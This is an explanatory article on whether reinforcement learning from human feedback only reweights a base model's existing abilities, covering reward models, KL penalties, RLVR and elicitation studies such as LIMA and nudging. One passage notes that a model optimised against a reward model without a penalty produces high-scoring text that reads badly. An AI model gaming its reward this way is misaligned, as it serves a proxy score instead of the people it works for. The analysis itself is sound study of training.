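# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a wrapper on language models: what it changes and what it leaves unchanged about their capabilities

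## How human feedback turns a text predictor into an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well with that network. The method began outside language in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, with people choosing between clips of behaviour. OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-3 in the 2022 InstructGPT project and then to ChatGPT, and the leading chat assistants have since been trained with some version of it.

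Many people describe RLHF as a wrapper. In this view, a language model gets its knowledge and skills from learning to predict text, and RLHF shifts its completions toward social norms and user preferences without changing those underlying abilities. If this view is right, a developer who has thoroughly measured a model's abilities before RLHF already knows what it can do afterwards, and nobody should count on RLHF to fix a weakness that comes from prediction itself.

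### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or a syllable. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole continuation y after a prompt x is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) · π(t₂ | x, t₁) · π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) · …

In pretraining, developers run a language model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. To write text with it, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

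*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2026), shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then added that Jeb Bush was governor of Florida that year, that John McCain was a senator from Arizona, that Bush signed an executive order on September 1, and, a few lines later, that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, replied that George W. Bush was the president in 2006, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

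Both outputs contain the right name. Many web pages run on the way the base model's text does, so that text isn't really a failed answer. The base model already had the fact, and later training changed how the model used it. This fits the wrapper picture, but it is an easy case because presidents' names appear so often on the web. The example doesn't show what happens to abilities that a base model has only weakly or not at all.

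### Demonstrations, comparisons, reinforcement

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after training it to predict text. The recipe that became standard has three steps, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out in detail in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

**Demonstrations.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some submitted by OpenAI's customers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining. Apart from the data, the main difference is that developers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions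 about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz would. After SFT, it answers "Paris". In an exercise Lambert suggests, a few hundred training steps are enough to turn the rambling of a base model with about a billion parameters into short answers that end cleanly. So SFT produces the most visible change, from continuing a text to answering a question, before anyone has compared two answers, though people often credit RLHF with it.

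Choosing the better of two answers is much easier than writing a rule that scores helpfulness, so contractors ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. To build the reward model, the researchers removed the SFT model's last layer and trained the resulting network on these comparisons to output one number for a prompt and an answer.

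The link between its scores and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here, x is the prompt, y and y′ are two answers, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for y, and P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The function σ turns any number z into a probability, and e is the base of natural logarithms.

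A user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow might get a blunt reply that tells them to practise and stop overthinking, or a warm one that acknowledges the stress before giving advice. If the reward model scores the warm reply 1 and the blunt reply 0, the formula predicts that raters will choose the warm one about 73% of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Scores of 11 and 10 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one). This term is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so training pulls the scores into line with raters' choices.

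The score estimates which response raters will pick, and nothing in the formula measures whether that response is true. Raters also disagree: the contractors in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings were not in their training data about 70% of the time.

**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step the SFT model answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective is to choose the model π that maximises

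E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π now means the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over prompts x from the dataset and answers y that π itself samples. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same prompts and answers. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under π₀. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

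Suppose the SFT model gives the blunt reply 90% of the time and the warm one 10%, with the scores from before. Its average reward is 0.1. Moving to an even split raises the average reward to 0.5, at a divergence of 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. With β = 0.1 the objective rises from 0.1 to about 0.45, so the move pays. With β = 1 it falls to about −0.01, and the model does better to stay closer to where it was. (The objective also has an exact solution, in which each answer keeps its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward.)

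Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a model trained to maximize the score without the penalty ends up producing high-scoring text that reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary text prediction back into this step because RLHF alone had lowered GPT-3's results on several public benchmarks.

In each round of training, the model answers a prompt from a dataset and the reward model scores the answer. The round ends there, and the next prompt doesn't depend on what the model wrote. If the answer is advice, nobody finds out what happens to a person who follows it.

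### Variants, and the difference between RLHF and RLVR

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. AI feedback replaces the human rater with another language model, sometimes given a written list of principles to judge by. This cuts the price of a comparison from a dollar or more to under a cent. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the output is correct.

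DPO and AI feedback are variations on RLHF. RLVR differs because it rewards correctness rather than approval. When the task is to sum the primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the model's final number and compare it with 77. For programming tasks, unit tests check the code. No such check exists for a request to explain opportunity cost clearly, so that kind of prompt needs raters.

Many developers also drop the KL penalty in RLVR, because a program that compares numbers is harder to exploit than a reward model. This lets the model move as far from its starting point as the reward takes it. Developers may also train on the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR popular in early 2025, took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. That share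 has been rising across the field. So when a current assistant solves a problem that its base model could not, RLHF may not be the cause, and RLVR is often the more likely explanation.

Developers now use all of these together. The pipeline in *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, starts with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and on agentic ones, where the model uses tools over many steps. The model then goes through a general stage for what the report calls human-style alignment, and a last round of training recovers skills that the later stages had eroded. Other developers train specialist models in parallel. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA put one model through SFT and RLVR, trained a set of specialised teachers, and merged their skills by distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and training moves its token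 probabilities toward the teachers'. The teachers for NVIDIA's later models, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), include an "alignment teacher" trained primarily with RLHF. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes just two specialists, one for agentic work and one for alignment.

### What "wrapper" can mean

In ordinary software, a wrapper sits outside the code it wraps, and language models can have such wrappers too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's system card for the models, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its safety classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8, where they do. The safeguards lower measured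 performance without changing the weights, so removing them restores the full model.

A prompt can have effects similar to those of training on human feedback. Anthropic reported that responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. It addressed this mainly by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation in its app, and left changes to training for future releases. But prompts have limits. When Ouyang and colleagues gave plain GPT-3 carefully chosen examples to get it to follow instructions, raters still preferred InstructGPT's outputs 71% of the time, compared with 85% against GPT-3 without the examples.

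Selection can improve the answers users see without changing the model's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. If a model gives a good answer one time in ten, ten samples will contain at least one good answer about 65% of the time, and a reliable reward model will give a good one the top score. The user sees good answers much more often, but they are all answers the model was already producing.

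RLHF changes the model's weights, so the deployed system does not contain an intact base model. The original remains only if a separate copy was saved. Calling RLHF a wrapper therefore means claiming that the change is small and that it affects which existing behaviours the model shows without adding new ones.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) write in *RLHF and IIA* that RLHF "steers AIs toward the more desirable among behaviors observed during pretraining". They also point out that fewer than a hundred thousand bits of human data can have a large effect on a model trained on trillions of bytes of text, which is a reason to think the change is small. They make the steering claim in the introduction to a paper about a flaw in how reward models treat choices among several answers, and they didn't test it. The argument from quantity is suggestive at best. A few bits of feedback can't add much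 knowledge to a model, but they can decide which behaviours it practises over a long training run, and that practice may build new capabilities.

Lambert's position on this question has varied, or at least his emphasis has. In a March lecture, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) said that base models determine the ceiling and that the job of post-training has been to reach it. In the November version of his textbook, he expects this view to hold only for light post-training, not for the compute-heavy training of frontier models. He also credits preference tuning mostly with changes in style, plus a smaller gain in capabilities. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, likewise describes post-training as both bringing out existing capabilities and developing new ones. But the survey's claim covers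 all of post-training, including RLVR, so it is compatible with viewing RLHF as a wrapper.

The order of the training stages only partly supports the wrapper metaphor. In the GLM-5 pipeline, human-style alignment comes late, as the metaphor implies. In Beam's, the alignment specialist and the agentic specialist train separately and then merge, so it is hard to say which one wraps the other.

### Two claims

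The wrapper description runs together two claims that need separate evidence.

- The first claim: RLHF changes how a model behaves but not what it is able to do.
- The second claim: RLHF leaves in place the limits a text predictor has when it makes decisions with real effects.

Both concern RLHF alone, not post-training as a whole. The first depends heavily on what "able" means, because a base model that gets a problem right once in a million attempts is able to solve it in some sense, but not a useful one. The second starts from the fact that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a writer put next. The right purchase order or medical instruction depends on its consequences, so a good prediction of what someone would have written may be a poor decision. RLHF scores the text of an answer and then ends the episode, so it isn't obvious how it would help.

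Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a base model writes stock orders for a shop. In one sample out of twenty, it works out how the order would affect next month's stock. In the rest, it writes whatever a typical manager's log would show next. Raters prefer the reasoned orders, and RLHF raises their share to nineteen in twenty. The first claim is true here because the model could already write such orders, but the second is false because the model now bases most orders on their expected effects instead of imitating a manager.

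Suppose RLHF gives the model a skill it lacked, such as summarizing court rulings accurately, which the base model never did in ten thousand attempts. Then the first claim is false. The stock orders may still be imitations of managers' logs, since no rater saw what an order led to. If they are, the second claim still holds. A rise in exam scores after RLHF would be evidence against the first claim but would have very little bearing on the second.

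## What reweighting a model's answers can and cannot do

The RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, has an exact solution. For a prompt x, the model that maximises it gives each answer y the probability

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here exp(z) means e to the power z, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. RLHF done perfectly would therefore take the probabilities that were already there and multiply each by a factor that depends on its reward. The usual theoretical case for the first claim, that RLHF changes behaviour and not ability, rests on this formula. (Most writers on this question treat π₀ as the base model and not the SFT model, which makes no difference to the algebra.)

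### Where the formula comes from

Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Both terms of the objective are averages over the answers that π gives, so

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

= −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

= β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The second line moves the reward inside the logarithm. The third uses π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) = Z · π*(y). Training can't change β · log Z, because Z depends only on the starting model and the rewards. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) gives a similar proof.

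Suppose a model answers a word problem with a quick wrong guess, the right number with no working, or the right number with clear working.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Right, no working | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Right, with working | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

With β = 1, the three products are 0.70, 0.25 · e ≈ 0.68 and 0.05 · e³ ≈ 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, about 2.38, gives tuned probabilities of about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. Halving β squares each exponential factor, which raises the probability of the third answer, originally 0.05, to about 0.89.

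For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

log[π*(a) / π*(b)] = log[π₀(a) / π₀(b)] + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

A fourth answer with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ would become as likely as the wrong guess if its reward were higher by β · log(0.70 / 10⁻⁹), or about 20.4β. With β = 1, a reward advantage of 16.4 would still leave it about fifty times rarer than the wrong guess, while an advantage of 24.4 would make it about fifty times more common. A behaviour can therefore seem to appear from nowhere during tuning, as Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, although the formula has only rescaled a probability that was already above zero.

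### The base model as prior, the reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret RLHF this way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence that an answer is good, and the tuned model approximates the posterior.

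Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. With β = 1, tuning therefore multiplies the model's old odds between the answers by the raters' odds. In the example of the nervous speaker, the blunt and warm replies started at 90% and 10%, with rewards of 0 and 1. Raters favour the warm reply by about 2.7 to 1, so its odds rise from 1:9 to 2.7:9, a probability of 23%. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the old odds by the raters' odds raised to the tenth power, and the warm reply's probability rises to 99.96%.

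Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model that maximises reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so it would write the same poem every time it was asked for one. They cite such collapse in translation, summarisation and dialogue, and conclude that staying near the prior accounts for RLHF's success better than maximising reward does. They acknowledge that the Bayesian account doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the divergence in RLHF experiments, and that it offers little help in choosing β.

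The best argument for calling RLHF a wrapper comes from the Bayesian reading. Korbak observes that software can sample from a posterior without any training, by discarding unacceptable answers and drawing again. In the word problem with β = 1, a filter could keep every answer that shows clear working, 14% of the bare right numbers and 5% of the wrong guesses. The kept answers would have exactly the tuned model's proportions (0.29, 0.29 and 0.42), and each would take about eight draws to get. So at its optimum, the only thing RLHF adds to a filtered base model is a saving in draws. But for an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the base model, that saving is around a billion draws, which is hard to call a mere convenience.

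### From the formula to the first claim

To get from the formula to the first claim, one needs roughly these premises:

- A model is able to give an answer if it gives that answer any probability above zero.
- β is large enough to keep the tuned model close to the base model.
- Training ends at π*.
- Ratings on some prompts don't change the answers to others.

Multiplying a probability of zero always gives zero, so if all of these assumptions held, RLHF could only change how often a model gives answers it could already give. None of them holds up well, though one fails in a way that supports the first claim.

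**Any probability above zero.** A language model computes its token probabilities with a function that never outputs exactly zero. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives any particular 200-token proof a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. By this standard it is able to prove every theorem with a proof of that length, and no training could ever add an ability to anything. The word "reweighting" is just as empty. For any target distribution q, one can set r = β · log(q/π₀) and describe the move from π₀ to q as a reweighting; Li and Liu do this for supervised fine-tuning. A medical expert is, in this sense, a reweighted generator of random words. (Exact zeros do arise when engineers impose them. The makers of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a Chinese open-weight model, cut off the least likely tokens when sampling answers for reinforcement learning.)

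The formula keeps the tuned model close to the original only if β is large compared with the differences in reward, because only the ratio r/β matters. With β = 0.05, a lead of one point, the same as the warm reply's lead over the blunt one, multiplies an answer's relative odds by hundreds of millions. The answer with probability 10⁻⁹ would need a lead of only about that size to become likely.

*DAPO* (2025), an RLVR recipe for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also sets β to zero, and the DeepSeek-V3.2 team found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. But in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch got worse over time without the penalty when reward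 came only at the end of a task. That penalty, however, kept each model close to a recent version of itself rather than to a base model.

Even without a KL penalty, most algorithms limit each step. With the usual setting, once a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.012, raising it further in the same round of sampling and updating doesn't improve the training objective. But 25 such rounds could carry it past 0.9, so the limit slows the change without capping its total size. RLHF keeps the KL penalty more often than post-training in general, so it is safer there to assume that the model stays close to its starting point. How safe depends on numbers that developers seldom publish together.

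Training may not reach π\*, because the formula for π\* takes every possible answer into account, while training learns only from the answers it samples. If a developer draws 16 answers to a prompt on each of 1,000 passes, the chance of drawing a particular answer with probability 10⁻⁹ is about 1 in 60,000. That answer may be the most likely one under π\*, but training will almost certainly never sample it or measure its reward.

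Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to a prompt and scores each one against the group's average. *ExTra* (2026) states in a lemma that if every answer in the group earns the same reward, the reward contributes nothing to the update. This happens when the answers are all wrong or all right, and the DAPO team discards prompts of both kinds. For one set of synthetic tasks, the DeepSeek-V3.2 team kept only the tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

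In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove how much feedback a model needs to go further. In their setting, each prompt has one correct answer, and a checker marks complete answers right or wrong. The number of checks that training needs grows with 1/α, where α is the base model's probability of the correct answer. If the base model is no better than chance on an answer of 20 tokens with 10 options each, training needs on the order of 10²⁰ checks, and in the worst case no other algorithm does much better. If the checker marks each token as the model writes it, the number falls to the order of 20 × 10 = 200. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised the chance of a correct answer across most of the range of difficulty, but both models scored zero on the hardest problems.

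This supports the first claim more strongly than the formula does, because real training has less reach than the optimum. The support is weaker for RLHF for two reasons. First, the proofs cover a model whose internal features stay frozen while only the last layer learns, but real tuning changes the features too. Second, a reward model gives graded scores, so it can score a slightly less poor answer above a poor one. Each round of training samples from the updated model, so if there are better-scoring steps along the way, an answer that was one in a million at the start may be one in a hundred halfway through.

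Training also stops well before it converges, so results about training to convergence only suggest what happens in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold has much the same effect as a penalty, but that the Bayesian result probably doesn't hold exactly in that case.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the answers to prompts that were never in the training set.

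In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on two operations on five-digit strings. One rotates the string to the left, so 52814 becomes 28145, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 28145 becomes 58145. The models were trained on each operation alone until they were nearly perfect. Qu then tested them on 150 problems, each chaining two to four operations and using both kinds. None of the models solved any of the problems, even with 64 answers drawn for each. After reinforcement learning with a program scoring the answers, the two Qwen models still solved none, but Google's Gemma-3-1B got 47.6% right on the first attempt, averaged over three runs.

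Qu found in the Gemma logs that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 tries. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to learn a skill that carried over to problems it had never been seen to solve. This was a toy task with a tiny model, and the reward came from a checker rather than raters. But RLHF also updates weights that are shared across prompts, and the prompt-by-prompt formula doesn't account for this sharing.

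Generalisation can also let a model produce an answer that no one ever sampled. *FIPO* (2026) reports an earlier finding that reinforcement learning left a model's token probabilities identical at over 98% of steps. But suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on the other 2%, or 20 tokens, and training raises the probability of the right choice at each from 0.3 to 0.9. The chance of getting all 20 right rises from about 3 in 100 billion to 12%. The model could have learned each of those choices on a different problem.

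### Accessible support

If "any probability above zero" is too generous a test of ability, we can instead count only the behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, optimisation and divergence from the base model. Li and Liu call this set of behaviours the model's accessible support.

- Elicitation makes a model more reliable at something already within its accessible support.
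- Capability creation changes the accessible support, so that something previously out of practical reach comes within it.

Neither creating nor eliciting a capability is tied to a training method. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may create a capability, and reinforcement learning may just elicit one that already exists. Li and Liu divide the possibilities into four regimes.

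In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already gives the wanted answer often, and the training data contain many examples of it. For example, a base model asked for the capital of France sometimes continues with more quiz questions instead of answering, and training teaches it to answer every time. Much of the training in tone, format and instruction-following is also of this kind.

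In tail reweighting, the wanted answer is rare but turns up under repeated sampling. Suppose a model solves a competition problem once in 500 attempts and tuning raises that to one in two. Benchmark scores leap, and it looks like a new skill, but patience and a good filter would have got the same solution out of the base model. (Experiments that give base and tuned models hundreds of attempts each are designed to detect this.)

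Barrier-crossing discovery involves a chain of unlikely steps. If a software repair takes 12 steps and the model gets each one right one time in five, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 240 million. If a test can confirm each step before the next begins, allowing up to 20 tries per step will finish the repair about 87% of the time, with at most 240 tries in all. Li and Liu argue that reward alone doesn't get a model across such a barrier. Something else, such as search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps, has to change how the model generates attempts.

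In the last regime, the unsupported one, the model lacks what it needs to answer. Rewarding only complete, correct answers will not teach a model the 14-digit serial number of a machine delivered last week, because the model would have to guess the whole number before it earned any reward. A checker that marked each digit right or wrong would let the model find the number within 140 guesses, but the information would then come from the checker.

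Qu's experiment has measured counterparts for all four, although Qu uses a similar scheme with three regimes. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Regime | Training before reinforcement learning | Right on first attempt, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Both operations, plus 300 examples of chaining them | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Tail reweighting | Both operations, plus 100 examples of chaining | 6.4% → 45.2% |
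| Barrier-crossing discovery | Both operations, never chained | 0% → 0% |
| Unsupported | Rotation only | 0% → 0% |

In this case, 100 worked examples overcame the barrier after reinforcement learning alone had had no effect. Ordinary RLHF scores finished answers and supplies neither search nor tools, so under Li and Liu's scheme it should mostly produce the first two kinds of gain. This conclusion is a more careful version of the first claim.

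### What the framework leaves unmeasured

Li and Liu ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator. They also don't fix a number of attempts, though whether a change counts as elicitation or capability creation can depend entirely on that number. An answer that appears once in 10,000 samples is in the tail if the model gets 100,000 attempts but out of reach if it gets 100. In the tail-reweighting case above, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that Qwen solved at least once in 64 attempts from 18.0% to 48.2%. Bringing those additional problems within reach is by definition capability creation at 64 attempts, but the same run might count as pure elicitation at 10,000.

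Whether a skill counts as inside a model's accessible support also depends on the prompts used to test it. Gemma's chaining skill was just inside on the training prompts but outside on the test problems. Testing the component skills separately does not establish which regime a model is in either. Qwen3-1.7B checkpoints that had been trained on the digit operation only within 300 chained examples scored zero on it in isolation, yet solved 0.3% of the chained problems before reinforcement learning and 17.2% afterwards.

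Li and Liu answer the objection that reinforcement learning clearly creates capabilities in mathematics and code. They accept that new capabilities appear in these cases, but attribute them to the search, interaction or new information that came with the reward. This is reasonable, but it risks making their position unfalsifiable, because every reinforcement learning run samples thousands of answers and updates on the best, which is itself a kind of search.

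*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a more exact measure, the coverage profile. In the simplest case, with one right answer per prompt, this is the share of prompts on which the model's chance of giving that answer is 1/N or less. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. In one of their experiments, a model kept getting better at predicting its data while its coverage got worse, so a base model's prediction loss is a poor guide to what tuning can get out of it. The general definition compares the model's probabilities with those of the process that produced the data. Those probabilities are unknown for human text, so researchers usually can't calculate the profile and instead count successes over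 a fixed number of attempts.

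## What it means for a base model to have an ability already

To find out what a base model can do, researchers can sample it many times and count its successes, or give it a little help, such as a prompt or a few training examples, and see how well it performs. If very little help is enough, the help can't have contained the ability, so the model must have had it already. Much of the evidence for the first claim has this form, and most of that evidence goes back to a 2023 paper.

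### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a language model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that alignment (their term for instruction tuning and RLHF) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, and argued that if it is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a good base model.

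"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a base model already has the abilities of an assistant by training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with good answers. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, 50 came from an existing set of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200. The training used no reward model or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading assistants of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA could hold a conversation even though its training set contained none, and it got much better at this after training on just 30 example dialogues.

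The models compared with LIMA are all long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the study's design still matters because people continue to cite it as evidence that post-training adds only style. Most of the test prompts asked for advice, recipes, stories and similar things that have no single right answer, and the human comparison included no mathematics or coding benchmark. The percentages count ties in LIMA's favour. DaVinci003 was built on a different base model, so LIMA's lead over it doesn't show what RLHF would have added to LLaMA. The comparison also left out the untuned LLaMA, so it couldn't show which abilities LLaMA had before tuning.

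The hypothesis is that abilities come from pretraining and that bringing them out takes very little effort. The first claim depends only on the part about where abilities come from. But researchers can measure effort much more easily than origin, so they have mostly argued that an ability came from pretraining because it took little effort to bring out.

### Few examples, few parameters

*LIMA* argued from how few examples fine-tuning needed, and others have since made the same argument about reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples. It concludes that the fine-tuning only taught the model to write out reasoning it could already do, and that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. The second claim is true by definition,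 because a capability has to exist before it can be elicited, but it leaves open whether post-training can do more than elicit.

The number of examples is a poor measure of how much they teach. A single worked example of long division contains the whole procedure. In Qu's experiment with string operations, a small Qwen model had never solved some of the problems. 100 examples of chaining were enough to bring those problems within what Li and Liu call the model's accessible support.

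Counting changed parameters gives a firmer limit on what training added, because whatever the model learned has to fit into them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, or about two sentences of text. So where such a small change produces a large gain, most of the ability must already have been in the other billions of parameters.

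### No training at all

Prompts and decoding methods leave the base model's weights unchanged. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had a small tuned model supply a few words of a large base model's answer. The method builds on their observation that base models are least certain where tuning changes the text. When Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1, its tuned version ranked a different token first over 90% of the time. Where tuning changed the text, a much smaller tuned model usually favored similar tokens to the large tuned model.

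The method works like this:

1. The base model writes an answer token by token, and software checks the probability of its top choice each time.
2. As long as that probability is at or above a threshold (0.4 for Llama 2), the base model's token stays.
3. When the probability drops below the threshold, the small model reads the question and the answer so far, and supplies the next word.
4. The base model continues from there. The answer ends when the small model, writing up to 16 tokens ahead, reaches an end-of-text marker.

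In one question, Doxa eats one slice of apple, her sister eats one more than Doxa, and her brother eats one more than the sister. Asked for the total, the base model Llama 2 70B answered 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and then repeated the question. When a 7B chat model inserted some of the words, Llama 2 70B worked through four numbered steps and got 6. The inserted words were mostly ones like "Great", "1." and "So, let's", and they made up about a tenth of the text in most of the tests. The base model wrote most of the facts and reasoning.

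These are the scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, for two generations of Meta's models:

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model (70B) | 10.0% | 39.7% |
| Small tuned model (7B or 8B) | 25.5% | 73.3% |
| Large base model with nudges from the small one | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Large tuned model (70B) | 48.5% | 82.8% |

In the Llama 2 column, the base model alone solves 10% of the problems and the small model alone solves a quarter, but together they nearly match the large tuned model. The small model can't be the source of most of that score, so the 10% was a bad measure of the base model's arithmetic. A fixed prompt with three example answers raised the same base model to 47.3%. These two very different kinds of help brought it to almost the same score, just short of full tuning, which is good evidence that Llama 2's tuning mostly brought out mathematical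 ability the base model already had.

In the Llama 3 column, by contrast, nudging the large base model gave a worse result than using the small tuned model alone. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Meta's post-training for Llama 3, which targeted mathematics, coding and reasoning and left the small model better at these tasks than the large base model. The forum post *RL capability gains might mostly come from better self-elicitation* cites the Llama 2 result as a sign that reinforcement learning in general mostly helps models use abilities they already have. The Llama 3 result is a reason not to generalize that far from Llama 2. But it isn't clear evidence that RLHF itself adds abilities, because Llama 3's post-training included much more than RLHF.

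Low scores can understate the abilities of tuned models too. Llama 3's tuned 70B model scored 2.7% on a task that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. It wrote the letters as capitals, and the scoring required an exact match. When the scoring ignored capitalization, it got 94%.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) tests whether prompting alone can get a base model to reproduce a chat model's answers. By its definition, it is reasonable to say that a model has a capacity if a natural-language prompt can consistently bring it out. The researchers gave the 7B base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral a few example answers from the corresponding chat model, followed by a new question, and sampled five answers. They scored how closely two answers matched by dividing the number of word stems found in both by the number found in either.

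When Llama 2 Chat answers the same question twice, its two answers have an average overlap of 0.34 on one set of open-ended questions and 0.36 on another set, about controversial topics. With the best prompts, the base model's overlap with the chat model was 0.33 and 0.31. By this measure, the base model's answers can be nearly as similar to the chat model's answers as those are to each other.

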